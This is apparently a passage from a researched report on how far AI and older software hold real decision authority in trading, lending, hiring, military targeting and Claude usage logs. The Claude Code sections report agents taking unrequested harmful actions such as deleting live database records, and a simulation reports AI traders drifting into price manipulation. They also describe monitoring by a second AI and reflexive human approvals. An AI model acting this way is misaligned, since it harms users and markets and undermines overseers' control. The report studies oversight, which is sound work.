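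Robodebt would also have been easy to miss in a register. It relied on simple division, so an inventory of AI would not include it. The British *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* defines an algorithmic tool as one that uses "complex algorithms", which could exclude it too. The Dutch register has a wider scope and could have included the scheme, but only as a single entry, no more prominent than one for a system that schedules refuse collection. To see its importance, a reader would have needed to know how many debts it produced and what share of them anyone had checked.

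## Trading, lending, hiring and military targeting

In four other fields, regulators, researchers and journalists have tried to count the decisions machines make or measure how long people spend checking them. Estimates for share trading go back to at least 2009. For military targeting, the public evidence comes mainly from a few officers who spoke to reporters.

### Trading

A trading algorithm is a program that decides at least some details of an order to buy or sell, such as its timing, size or price. The fastest algorithms, used in high-frequency trading, place orders within tiny fractions of a second. According to the trade publication WatersTechnology, high-frequency trading accounts for just over half of trading volume in US shares and between 24% and 43% in Europe.

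Estimates of high-frequency trading's share of the market vary partly because the term has no precise legal definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) notes. WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself* cites the research firm Tabb Group's estimate of 51% of US shares traded and a newspaper's figure of 70%. The two figures may be compatible, because every trade has a buyer and a seller. If high-frequency firms do half of all the buying and selling and meet other traders at random, they are on at least one side of 75% of trades, so an analyst could report either 50% or 75% for the same market.

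These figures also leave out slower algorithms. A pension fund that wants to buy a million shares will often use software to split the order into thousands of smaller ones, so that the purchase doesn't push up the price. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, call the use of algorithms in trading "pervasive", as quoted in Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Report on Algorithmic Trading*. Programs therefore place a larger share of orders than high-frequency trading alone accounts for, though there seems to be no agreed figure.

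Very little of this began with modern AI. Tabb Group's estimate was higher in 2009, at 61%, than a few years later. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades on its own. The report presumably refers to newer AI systems, since automated trading is routine at large financial firms. If such a firm replaced its older programs with AI agents, the machine share of volume would stay the same.

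Staff at algorithmic trading firms choose the strategies, but the programs place orders too fast for anyone to approve each one. The staff's control depends on limits they set beforehand, such as how much money each strategy may risk, and on their ability to switch off a program that malfunctions.

### Circuit breakers

Exchanges can stop all the programs at once with a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. US markets adopted the first ones after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rule, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. A separate rule pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price moves too far from its recent average.

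An automatic trading pause takes effect without anyone having to notice a fault or work out its cause. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the SEC and the US futures regulator, describes how an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main share-index future for five seconds as its price plunged. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. They might have recovered anyway, but the timing suggests that even a very short pause can break a chain of programs reacting to one another.

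Some individual shares kept falling after the pause, and over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below their level moments earlier. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. Exchanges can therefore stop automated trading and, within limits, undo the trades it has made.

People with the authority to stop a program also need to be able to tell which program to stop. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders into the market. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight's staff took about 45 minutes to stop it and made the problem worse by removing new code from servers that were working correctly. The firm lost more than $460 million. Its staff had formal authority over the software throughout, but a limit that cut off the orders automatically would have protected the firm far better.

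Regulators are now considering similar safeguards for AI agents. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed how agents are changing markets and payments. Euronext reports her view that firms probably can't keep a human in the loop for everything an agent does. The Bank is considering circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across the whole market if AI models went wrong.

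A circuit breaker triggered by falling prices would miss slower problems. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton business school simulation in which AI trading programs never communicated but gradually arrived at what amounted to price manipulation by responding to one another's moves. Prices in such a market could stay stable while customers paid too much.

### Lending and insurance

The best official data on AI in finance come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It covered 118 firms, including banks, insurers and investment companies, and found that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Of the uses with some automation, 24% (about 13% of all uses) were semi-autonomous, meaning that the AI made a range of decisions itself and people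 were supposed to oversee critical or ambiguous ones.

The design of a semi-autonomous system affects how much a person can correct. If lending software refers only applications with low confidence scores to a credit officer, the officer never sees the errors that received high scores.

Like the government inventories, the survey counts uses rather than decisions, so the 2% could cover a very large number of decisions or very few. Firms also rated the materiality of their uses, which reflects impact on the business. They rated 16% as high and 62% as low. The published results don't show how firms rated the fully autonomous uses.

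Full automation can be rare among a country's AI uses but normal for a particular kind of loan. Upstart, a US company whose models assess borrowers for banks and other lenders, reported that about nine in ten of the loans made through its platform in 2024 were fully automated. The figure comes from one company and covers only loans that were made, so it doesn't show who decided the refusals.

Automated lending is also much older than the current wave of AI. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac introduced automated underwriting in the United States in 1995. The most common type of model in the 2024 British survey was gradient boosting, at 32% of uses. It combines many small decision trees into one prediction and was well established before chatbots. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up 17% of uses. Firms gave them somewhat less important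 work, rating 12% of these uses as highly material.

The next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), included questions about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
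|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The 2% in the last row and the 2% from 2024 measure different things, so the match doesn't show that nothing changed. The 2024 figure is a share of AI uses, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms and amounts to about two firms. The 2026 figure would count a firm with one broadly autonomous agent the same as a firm with a thousand. The two editions also had different respondents and scope, and the regulators caution against comparing them directly.

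Firms' plans are more informative about the decisions that matter most to customers and markets. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 52% of finance firms used agentic AI, according to Banking Exchange. As in the surveys of firms in general, far more firms have agents than give them authority.

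The 2026 edition gives more cause for concern about whether firms could take decisions back. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety. According to DIGIT, 94% of firms had an AI policy or set of standards, but only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously, and about half reported reviewing them periodically.

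### What financial regulators could track

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) sets out indicators that would fill some of these gaps. The Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Fewer than half collected data on AI annually, and none did so more often. The Board concluded that monitoring was still at an early stage.

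The Board suggests tracking how much decision-making is automated, including how far firms keep a human in the loop. Another suggested indicator is how autonomously AI models choose trading strategies, make credit decisions and allocate assets in key markets. The Board includes this because models that act without human intervention may be more likely to move markets in the same direction at once. It also suggests counting how many institutions use each of the most popular pre-trained models, which could reveal a shared dependence that no single bank's records would show.

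Regulators can't yet measure that danger directly. The Board found no available measure of how AI models interact in markets, and little empirical evidence that they have made prices move together. It cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), who used ChatGPT's outages as a natural experiment and found that they were robustly associated with trading volume, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. So at least some investors were relying on ChatGPT enough for its absence to be visible in the market. We can't tell from the outages whether ChatGPT had been choosing their trades or only summarising the news for them, but the method is promising because it lets researchers observe what people do when AI is briefly unavailable.

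### Hiring

Job seekers often read that software rejects 75% of applications before a person sees them. Attempts to trace the figure end at Preptel, a now-defunct company that sold help with getting résumés past such software. Preptel published no data or method to support the number, so it isn't evidence of how many applications software rejects.

For *Hidden Workers*, Fuller, Raman and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Of these, 88% said their company's hiring process screened out qualified candidates for high-skill jobs because they didn't match the exact criteria in the job description. Some later articles misreported this as software rejecting 88% of qualified candidates, but the figure is a share of executives and doesn't measure how often qualified candidates are rejected.

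The same survey found that more than 90% of employers used recruitment software to filter or rank candidates at the start. Filtering and ranking give the software different powers. A filter rejects anyone who doesn't meet a requirement, such as holding a licence, and usually applies a fixed rule that someone at the company chose. A ranking keeps every candidate on the list, but a recruiter may stop reading long before the end.

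Suppose 250 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 25 applications, interviews five people and hires one. A survey would record this as a human decision because the recruiter made the final choice, but 225 of the 249 rejected applicants, or 90%, were rejected unread because of the ranking. This is agenda control, and its extent depends on how far down the list the recruiter reads, which an employer could easily log.

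Counting the job applications rejected using software doesn't establish whether people, simple rules or AI made the decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that screening tools from Workday, a personnel software company, discriminated against him by race, age and disability. When the court allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action in 2025, it cited Workday's statement that customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the relevant period. That total includes applications that recruiters read and declined, as well as those that failed a simple rule about work permits. Workday maintains that its customers make the hiring decisions. One of the applicant's rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which strongly suggests that no recruiter read the application. But a yes-or-no question on the form could have produced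 that rejection without any AI.

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of any automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The city's definition covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. This is close to a test of whether the tool has real authority, but employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet it. The 373 employers without a published audit might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have judged that their recruiters still make the final decision.

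Employers might also not know because outside suppliers often provide the AI. In the 2024 British finance survey, outside suppliers provided 65% of the AI uses in human resources, the highest share of any business area.

Newer AI is starting to conduct job interviews. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants whom the AI interviewed received 12% more job offers and were 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. The recruiters seem to have made better choices with the information the AI collected. Their influence over who was hired may therefore have grown in the sense that matters most to an employer, even though they no longer conducted those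 interviews themselves.

### Military targeting

Armed forces gave machines some authority to fire decades ago. The US Navy has used the Phalanx gun to defend ships against missiles since 1980. A missile may leave no time for a person to decide, so once the crew has switched the gun to automatic, it can detect, track and shoot at a target by itself. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing the airmen aboard. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later found that the Patriot system also operated largely automatically and that its crews had been trained to trust the software.

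AI's newer role is recommending what to attack. Israel's former military chief Aviv Kochavi said in 2023 that his forces had once identified about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system had produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. He said they attacked about half of those. This acceptance rate is lower than for many of the systems in this section, but officers may have lacked the aircraft or time to attack the rest, rather than finding fault with them.

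*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, gives the most detailed account of how people review such recommendations. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham about a system called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

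The officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred names before relying on the system and found it about 90% accurate. If that rate held across the list, around 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking only the target's sex would catch the women among them, but officers would still approve nearly all the men listed by mistake. The Israeli military disputes this account. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that it doesn't use AI to identify militants, and that analysts examine each target independently. All six officers were anonymous, and no outside body has published records that would confirm either account.

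American officers have described a similar pace, with less at stake because much of their evidence comes from exercises. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, Manson (2024) reported for Bloomberg on Maven, a US system that finds possible targets in images and other data. A targeting officer told her that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven (45 seconds each), compared with 30 without it (two minutes each). Officials said that people correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Those figures are old by the standards of AI, but at the time the officer was working faster by relying on a system that was less accurate than people at this task.

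*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that a US Army unit using Maven aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to pursue or dismiss. Its targeting cell of about 20 people did work that had taken more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Having fewer staff may also make the arrangement harder to reverse.

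Pentagon policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't set a minimum time for review or require a person to approve every target. International commitments are vaguer. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks recorded this. The White House's published account of President Biden's November 2024 meeting with Xi did record their agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even in writing, "involved" would be a weak standard, because the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name was involved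 in every decision.

### Where AI decides most, and where mistakes last

Machines act without human approval most often in trading, where mistakes are among the easiest to undo. An exchange can cancel clearly mistaken trades the same day, and a firm can usually sell what it bought by accident, though perhaps at a ruinous loss. A wrongly refused borrower can complain or try another lender, though switching may not help if the new lender buys the same score. No one can reverse a mistaken air strike, and in military targeting the documented systems mostly recommend targets for a person to approve.

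Formally, then, people have kept the decisions that are hardest to undo. Aghion and Tirole's model would predict this, since a principal first gives away the decisions that matter least to her. But if the accounts of 20 to 72 seconds per decision are right, an officer choosing whom to attack may give each case less attention than a recruiter gives a promising résumé, and the software may have much of the real authority. The clearest exception to formal human control is air defence, where machines can kill without a person approving each shot.

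Hiring is easy to underrate in this comparison because its mistakes are harder to detect than those in trading. Rejected applicants can apply elsewhere, but they rarely learn why they were turned down, and the employer never finds out how well they would have done the job. Trading mistakes show up as losses within hours, so firms have a strong reason to find and fix them. A ranking that wrongly put good candidates at the bottom could run for years without anyone noticing, and by then other people would have the jobs.

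## What usage logs show about who decides

A city's rules might require a clerk to approve every large invoice that its AI payment agent prepares, but only a log of her clicks would show that she approved 200 of them in ten minutes. AI companies hold similar logs for millions of people. The most detailed analyses of who decides use records from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The records cover Claude.ai, a chat service; Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a user's instructions; and the API, through which other companies build Claude into their own products.

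The software directly records some figures, such as how long an agent ran or whether the user clicked "approve". Others need interpretation, so a Claude model reads each transcript and answers a fixed question, such as who made a decision. Researchers see only totals, which protects users' privacy. Clicks and running times are more reliable, but the model's judgments come closer to measuring control.

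### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of Claude Code's turns, the stretches of work that end when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

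Most turns were still very short, and the growth in the longest turns reflects what a small number of users allowed. That growth was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that people's habits and tasks were changing as well as the technology. But running time is a rough measure of autonomy. A model that works twice as fast has shorter turns even if it makes the same decisions, and an agent waiting half an hour for a slow test to finish isn't deciding anything.

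Anthropic also thinks people gave Claude less freedom than it could have handled. METR, which evaluates AI models, had estimated that one Claude model could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The comparison is loose because METR's figure is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs. If Anthropic is right, people were choosing to limit Claude's freedom, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

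At the time, Claude Code by default required users to approve each action, but they could turn approvals off. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned them off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, versus 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw Claude, but had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong.

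That is plausible, but the data are also consistent with less oversight. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more trusting from the start. People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupted for the same mix of reasons, they interrupted to give Claude context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

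Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, which gave it some agenda control because the user decided among options it had selected. This kind of oversight also depends on Claude detecting its own uncertainty. Claude would not stop to ask about a mistake it was confident in, just as lending software that refers only low-confidence cases to an officer would not refer its confident mistakes.

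### Commands and plans

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported how users responded when Claude Code asked for permission. They approved 97% of requests to carry out an action and rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

A 3% override rate is hard to interpret by itself, because most commands are probably harmless. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, and most of the 1,053 paid testers in its experiment approved a planted dangerous command, which supports that view. The figure for plans is more informative, because people who reject nearly two plans in five can't be approving by reflex and must have real authority over many of the plans they see. A plan is also easier to judge than a command, because it arrives once, in ordinary language, before work begins, whereas commands can arrive by the dozen in notation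 that many users can't read.

Still, some rejections may only be requests for a small change, and the users who look at plans may be unusually careful. The 39% also doesn't cover sessions in which Claude never presented a plan.

Many actions never prompt a permission request. A quarter of interactive sessions started with these requests switched off. As of June 2026, about half of the active users who ran Claude Code from a command line had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and some of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. If a user's rules cover three-quarters of an agent's actions and she rejects 3% of the rest, she overrides less than 1% of all its actions.

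In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Claude then usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for approval. If it is blocked three times in a row or twenty times in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default.

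This large transfer of decisions didn't require any user to decide that Claude deserved more trust. It was still sanctioned, since users can switch back and companies can set their own default. But some control moved from users to Anthropic, which writes most of the rules that the checking system applies, much as Park describes for vendors who train business models. The change also means that figures from before and after it aren't directly comparable. A rise in unapproved actions after August 2026 would reflect Anthropic's choice of default as well as users' choices, just as the Census Bureau's new wording raised measured AI use without any firm changing its behaviour.

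Removing manual approval may not have made anyone less safe. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, which may explain some of the difference, and the figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session.

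Some engineers keep manual approval for the work where a mistake would do the most harm. Vorwerck interviewed one at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure, and one at the health technology company Garner Health who doesn't let Claude message other people without approval. This is the selective delegation that Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, though, so they don't show how common the practice is.

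### A million actions

To cover a wider range of agents than Claude Code alone, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API. A tool call is a single use of a tool by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible.

The 73% is an upper bound on the human involvement visible in the data. When researchers checked Claude's judgments by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. So at least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000, had no visible human involvement. But Anthropic can't see what its customers do with the results. For example, an insurer's agent might draft rejections with nobody watching, and an employee might read every draft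 the next morning. The share of actions that a person reviews at some point could therefore be above or below 73%.

Humans were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, compared with 67% for more complex work. A complex task takes more steps, so approving each one is less practical. This is a reason to expect the share of calls with human involvement to fall as agents take on longer tasks, even if people's attitudes don't change.

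An agent takes many actions, so a 0.8% rate of irreversible actions can affect a much larger share of sessions. If an agent took 40 actions in a session, about the usual number in Claude Code, and irreversible ones occurred at random, about 27% of sessions would include at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would make the real percentage lower. Mistakes among the other 99.2% of actions can be undone only if somebody notices them in time.

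Counting tool calls also gives the most weight to agents that work in many small steps. An agent that edits a file 200 times counts 200 times, while one that refuses an insurance claim in a single step counts once. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The calls did include some from finance and medicine. Claude scored one group, which traded cryptocurrency for profit, at 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. It scored another, which retrieved patients' medical records, at 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated. The sample is good evidence about programming but very weak evidence about most key societal functions.

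### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to count decisions directly, using about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model lists every meaningful decision in each transcript. It labels a decision as planning if it concerns what to do, which approach to take or what counts as finished, and as execution if it concerns how to do the work, such as which files to change or what code to write. It also attributes each decision to the user or to Claude, which gives the user's share of each type.

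On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In a hypothetical example, an official in a city housing department asks Claude Code for a program that ranks 3,000 applicants for social housing, and the model finds nine decisions in the transcript.

| Decision | Type | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank applicants by need | Planning | Official |
| Judge need by income, family size and current housing | Planning | Official |
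| Finish when every applicant has a rank | Planning | Official |
| Combine the three measures into one score | Planning | Claude |
| Use the department's latest spreadsheet | Execution | Official |
| Write the program in Python | Execution | Claude |
| Give the three measures equal weight | Execution | Claude |
| Count a blank income field as zero | Execution | Claude |
| Put the earlier application first in a tie | Execution | Claude |

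The official made three of the four planning decisions (75%), which concern what to build, and one of the five execution decisions (20%), which concern how to build it. Claude made the rest. These shares are close to those in an average session.

Counting a blank income as zero affects applicants, unlike the choice of Python. If 300 applicants skipped the question, the program treats them all as having no income. With only 200 flats available, that one line of code could determine who gets many of them. Equal weighting is arguably a policy that the city council should have set. So a single execution decision can determine the outcome of a plan even when a person made nearly all the planning decisions.

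The labels are also debatable. If the model had labeled the weighting a planning decision, the official's share of planning would fall from 75% to 60% and her share of execution would rise to 25% for the same session. If it had also listed each variable name as an execution decision, her share of execution would fall close to zero. Reporting planning and execution separately at least keeps many trivial coding choices from outweighing the few decisions about what to build, the same problem that arose from counting a firm's fraud checks alongside its board votes.

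Whether the official has lost control depends on whether she could find Claude's choice about blank incomes and change it. She could change it with one sentence, but finding it is harder. In a typical session, the user sends about four prompts, and each leads to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading all 9,600 words at an ordinary pace would take about 40 minutes, and much of the text might be code. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even there, non-technical staff would need half the work week to read everything their agents write.

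She might not need to read it all if she knew what to look for. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which rules a program must enforce, and catches the unusual month-end case that it mishandles. An experienced housing official might similarly ask how the program handles missing incomes, because she knows applicants often leave that question blank.

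The data offer some support for this. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, and people it rated as experts delegated more. Each of their prompts led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise reached verified success (backed by hard evidence such as passing tests) 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, while everyone else did so 5% to 7% of the time. Delegating more of the work was therefore not a sign that people had lost control of it.

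This evidence is partly circular, because the expertise rating and the judgment of success come from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude rather than the reverse, so a session that went well for other reasons could make its user look more expert. Passing tests also wouldn't prove the official's program was fair, since Claude might have built the same assumption about blank incomes into the tests.

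The split of decisions varied widely between sessions. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight where users made over 80% of the execution decisions. The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs with nobody there to respond, and Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer of the decisions in those runs, so the 70% figure probably overstates their share of planning across all Claude Code use. Repeating the count each year with the same method would be more informative than any single measurement, because it would show whether people's share of planning is falling.

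### Automation and augmentation in conversations

In a chat, the person usually has to act on an answer before it affects anything, so she can ignore it. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides conversations into automation and augmentation. In automation, Claude completes a task with little input from the user. She either gives an instruction and takes the result (a "directive" conversation) or only passes back corrections. In augmentation, the user learns something, has Claude check her work, or develops work with it.

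Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, give the shares on Claude.ai over most of 2025.

| Month | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Between January and August, users seemed to be shifting rapidly toward handing over whole tasks, but about half of that change had reversed by November. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as memory that carries over between conversations, encouraged people to work more collaboratively. Anthropic (2026) reports in the March edition of the Index that augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026.

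The reversal doesn't necessarily mean that anyone took decisions back, because coding was moving from the chat service to Claude Code over the same period. For example, if 40 of every 100 chats are about coding and users automate 60% of those and 35% of the others, the overall automation share is 45%. If half of the coding moves to Claude Code, the share among the remaining chats falls to 41%, even though nobody has become more cautious and the coders may be delegating more. The same edition found that users gave Claude slightly more autonomy on Claude.ai in February while augmentation was rising, which is possible because a conversation can have more back-and-forth and still leave more of the choices to the AI.

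Businesses that use Claude through the API delegate whole tasks more often than people who use Claude.ai. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classed 77% of businesses' API use as automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. The API figure had fallen sharply by February 2026, when Claude Code made up a large share of API traffic and was splitting its work into many small requests. The fall may therefore have more to do with the mix of traffic than with businesses choosing to delegate less.

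The June 2026 edition, from Anthropic (2026), instead scored Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5, according to how much it had to decide for itself. This newer scale is better for measuring control, and the two measures can give opposite results. "Translate this document" is a typical directive request and so counts as automation, but translation scores among the lowest for autonomy because the original text determines most of the output.

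On that scale, sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same type of output. To produce a blog post, the median chat or Cowork user took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code user wrote a single prompt. The gap shrank but didn't disappear when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same class of model. How much people delegate therefore seems to depend heavily on the product they use, as the change to auto mode also suggests.

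### Leading a conversation

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University examined more directly how much control people keep. They classified 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026 on a five-level scale that runs from the AI acting alone, through equal partnership, to complete human control. In 72% of the conversations, the human led and the AI assisted (the fourth level). In 18%, the AI worked alone or with minimal human input.

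The AI worked most independently on routine documents. It worked independently in 59% of conversations about making presentations and 53% of those about converting documents between formats, but in only 5% of those about personal medical guidance. How much people handed over also varied a lot within the same kind of task.

Of the conversations with an actionable task, 56% (about 37% of all conversations) involved something that affected other people, was hard to undo or could have a serious financial, legal or safety impact. From the lowest stakes to the highest, the average conversation grew from 6.5 turns to 12.4, and the share in which people used Claude's output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. This suggests that people pay more attention when the stakes are higher.

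At the highest stakes, however, people reworked Claude's output in 52% of conversations, compared with 60% one level below, and more often only asked it to explain itself. Shao and colleagues worry that oversight may weaken where people need it most. This pattern could also be sensible, since someone who receives a draft contract may need to understand it before they can safely change it.

A person can lead a conversation without controlling its outcome. A patient might ask all the questions about her treatment, then follow Claude's answer because she has no other advice and can't check it. Claude then has much of the real authority over her decision, as the scoring software had over the credit officer's. The low figure for medical guidance therefore can't show that people make their medical decisions independently. Finding out would require data on what they did after the conversation, which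 the logs don't include.

### When people defer

*Who's in Charge?*, the study that found users following AI-written scripts, looked for deference of this kind. Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, also co-wrote this study. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential if Claude confirms a false belief, or if the user hands over moral judgments or decisions that depend on their values.

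The study analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A Claude model rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user in three ways, from none to severe. Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe kinds were rarer but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, which the study describes as a conservative figure for a large chatbot, 0.076% would be 76,000 a day.

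Signs that harm had already occurred were even rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, the user had acted in a way they appeared to regret or that conflicted with their values. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets sending a message Claude wrote has little reason to come back and say so.

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software. The software rate is low partly because the rating scheme treats help with technical tasks as no threat to a user's agency, and because an initial filter removed purely technical conversations. The conversation in which the housing official let Claude decide how to treat blank incomes would be rated "none". The study measures whether people stay true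 to themselves in their own affairs, so its low rates aren't evidence that people control the institutions they work in.

Among over 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. It also rose within the highest-risk subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of the increase. But people who rate conversations are unusual, and the kind of person who does so may have changed. For example, complaints about simple errors may have declined as models made fewer of them, making personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

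Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Ratings were lower only where the transcript showed signs that users had acted against their values or judgment, often with regret. This complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that competition punishes bad AI. If people like deferring to AI at the time, customer satisfaction won't protect them, and a company that trains its models on these ratings could make the problem worse.

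### Models that judge models

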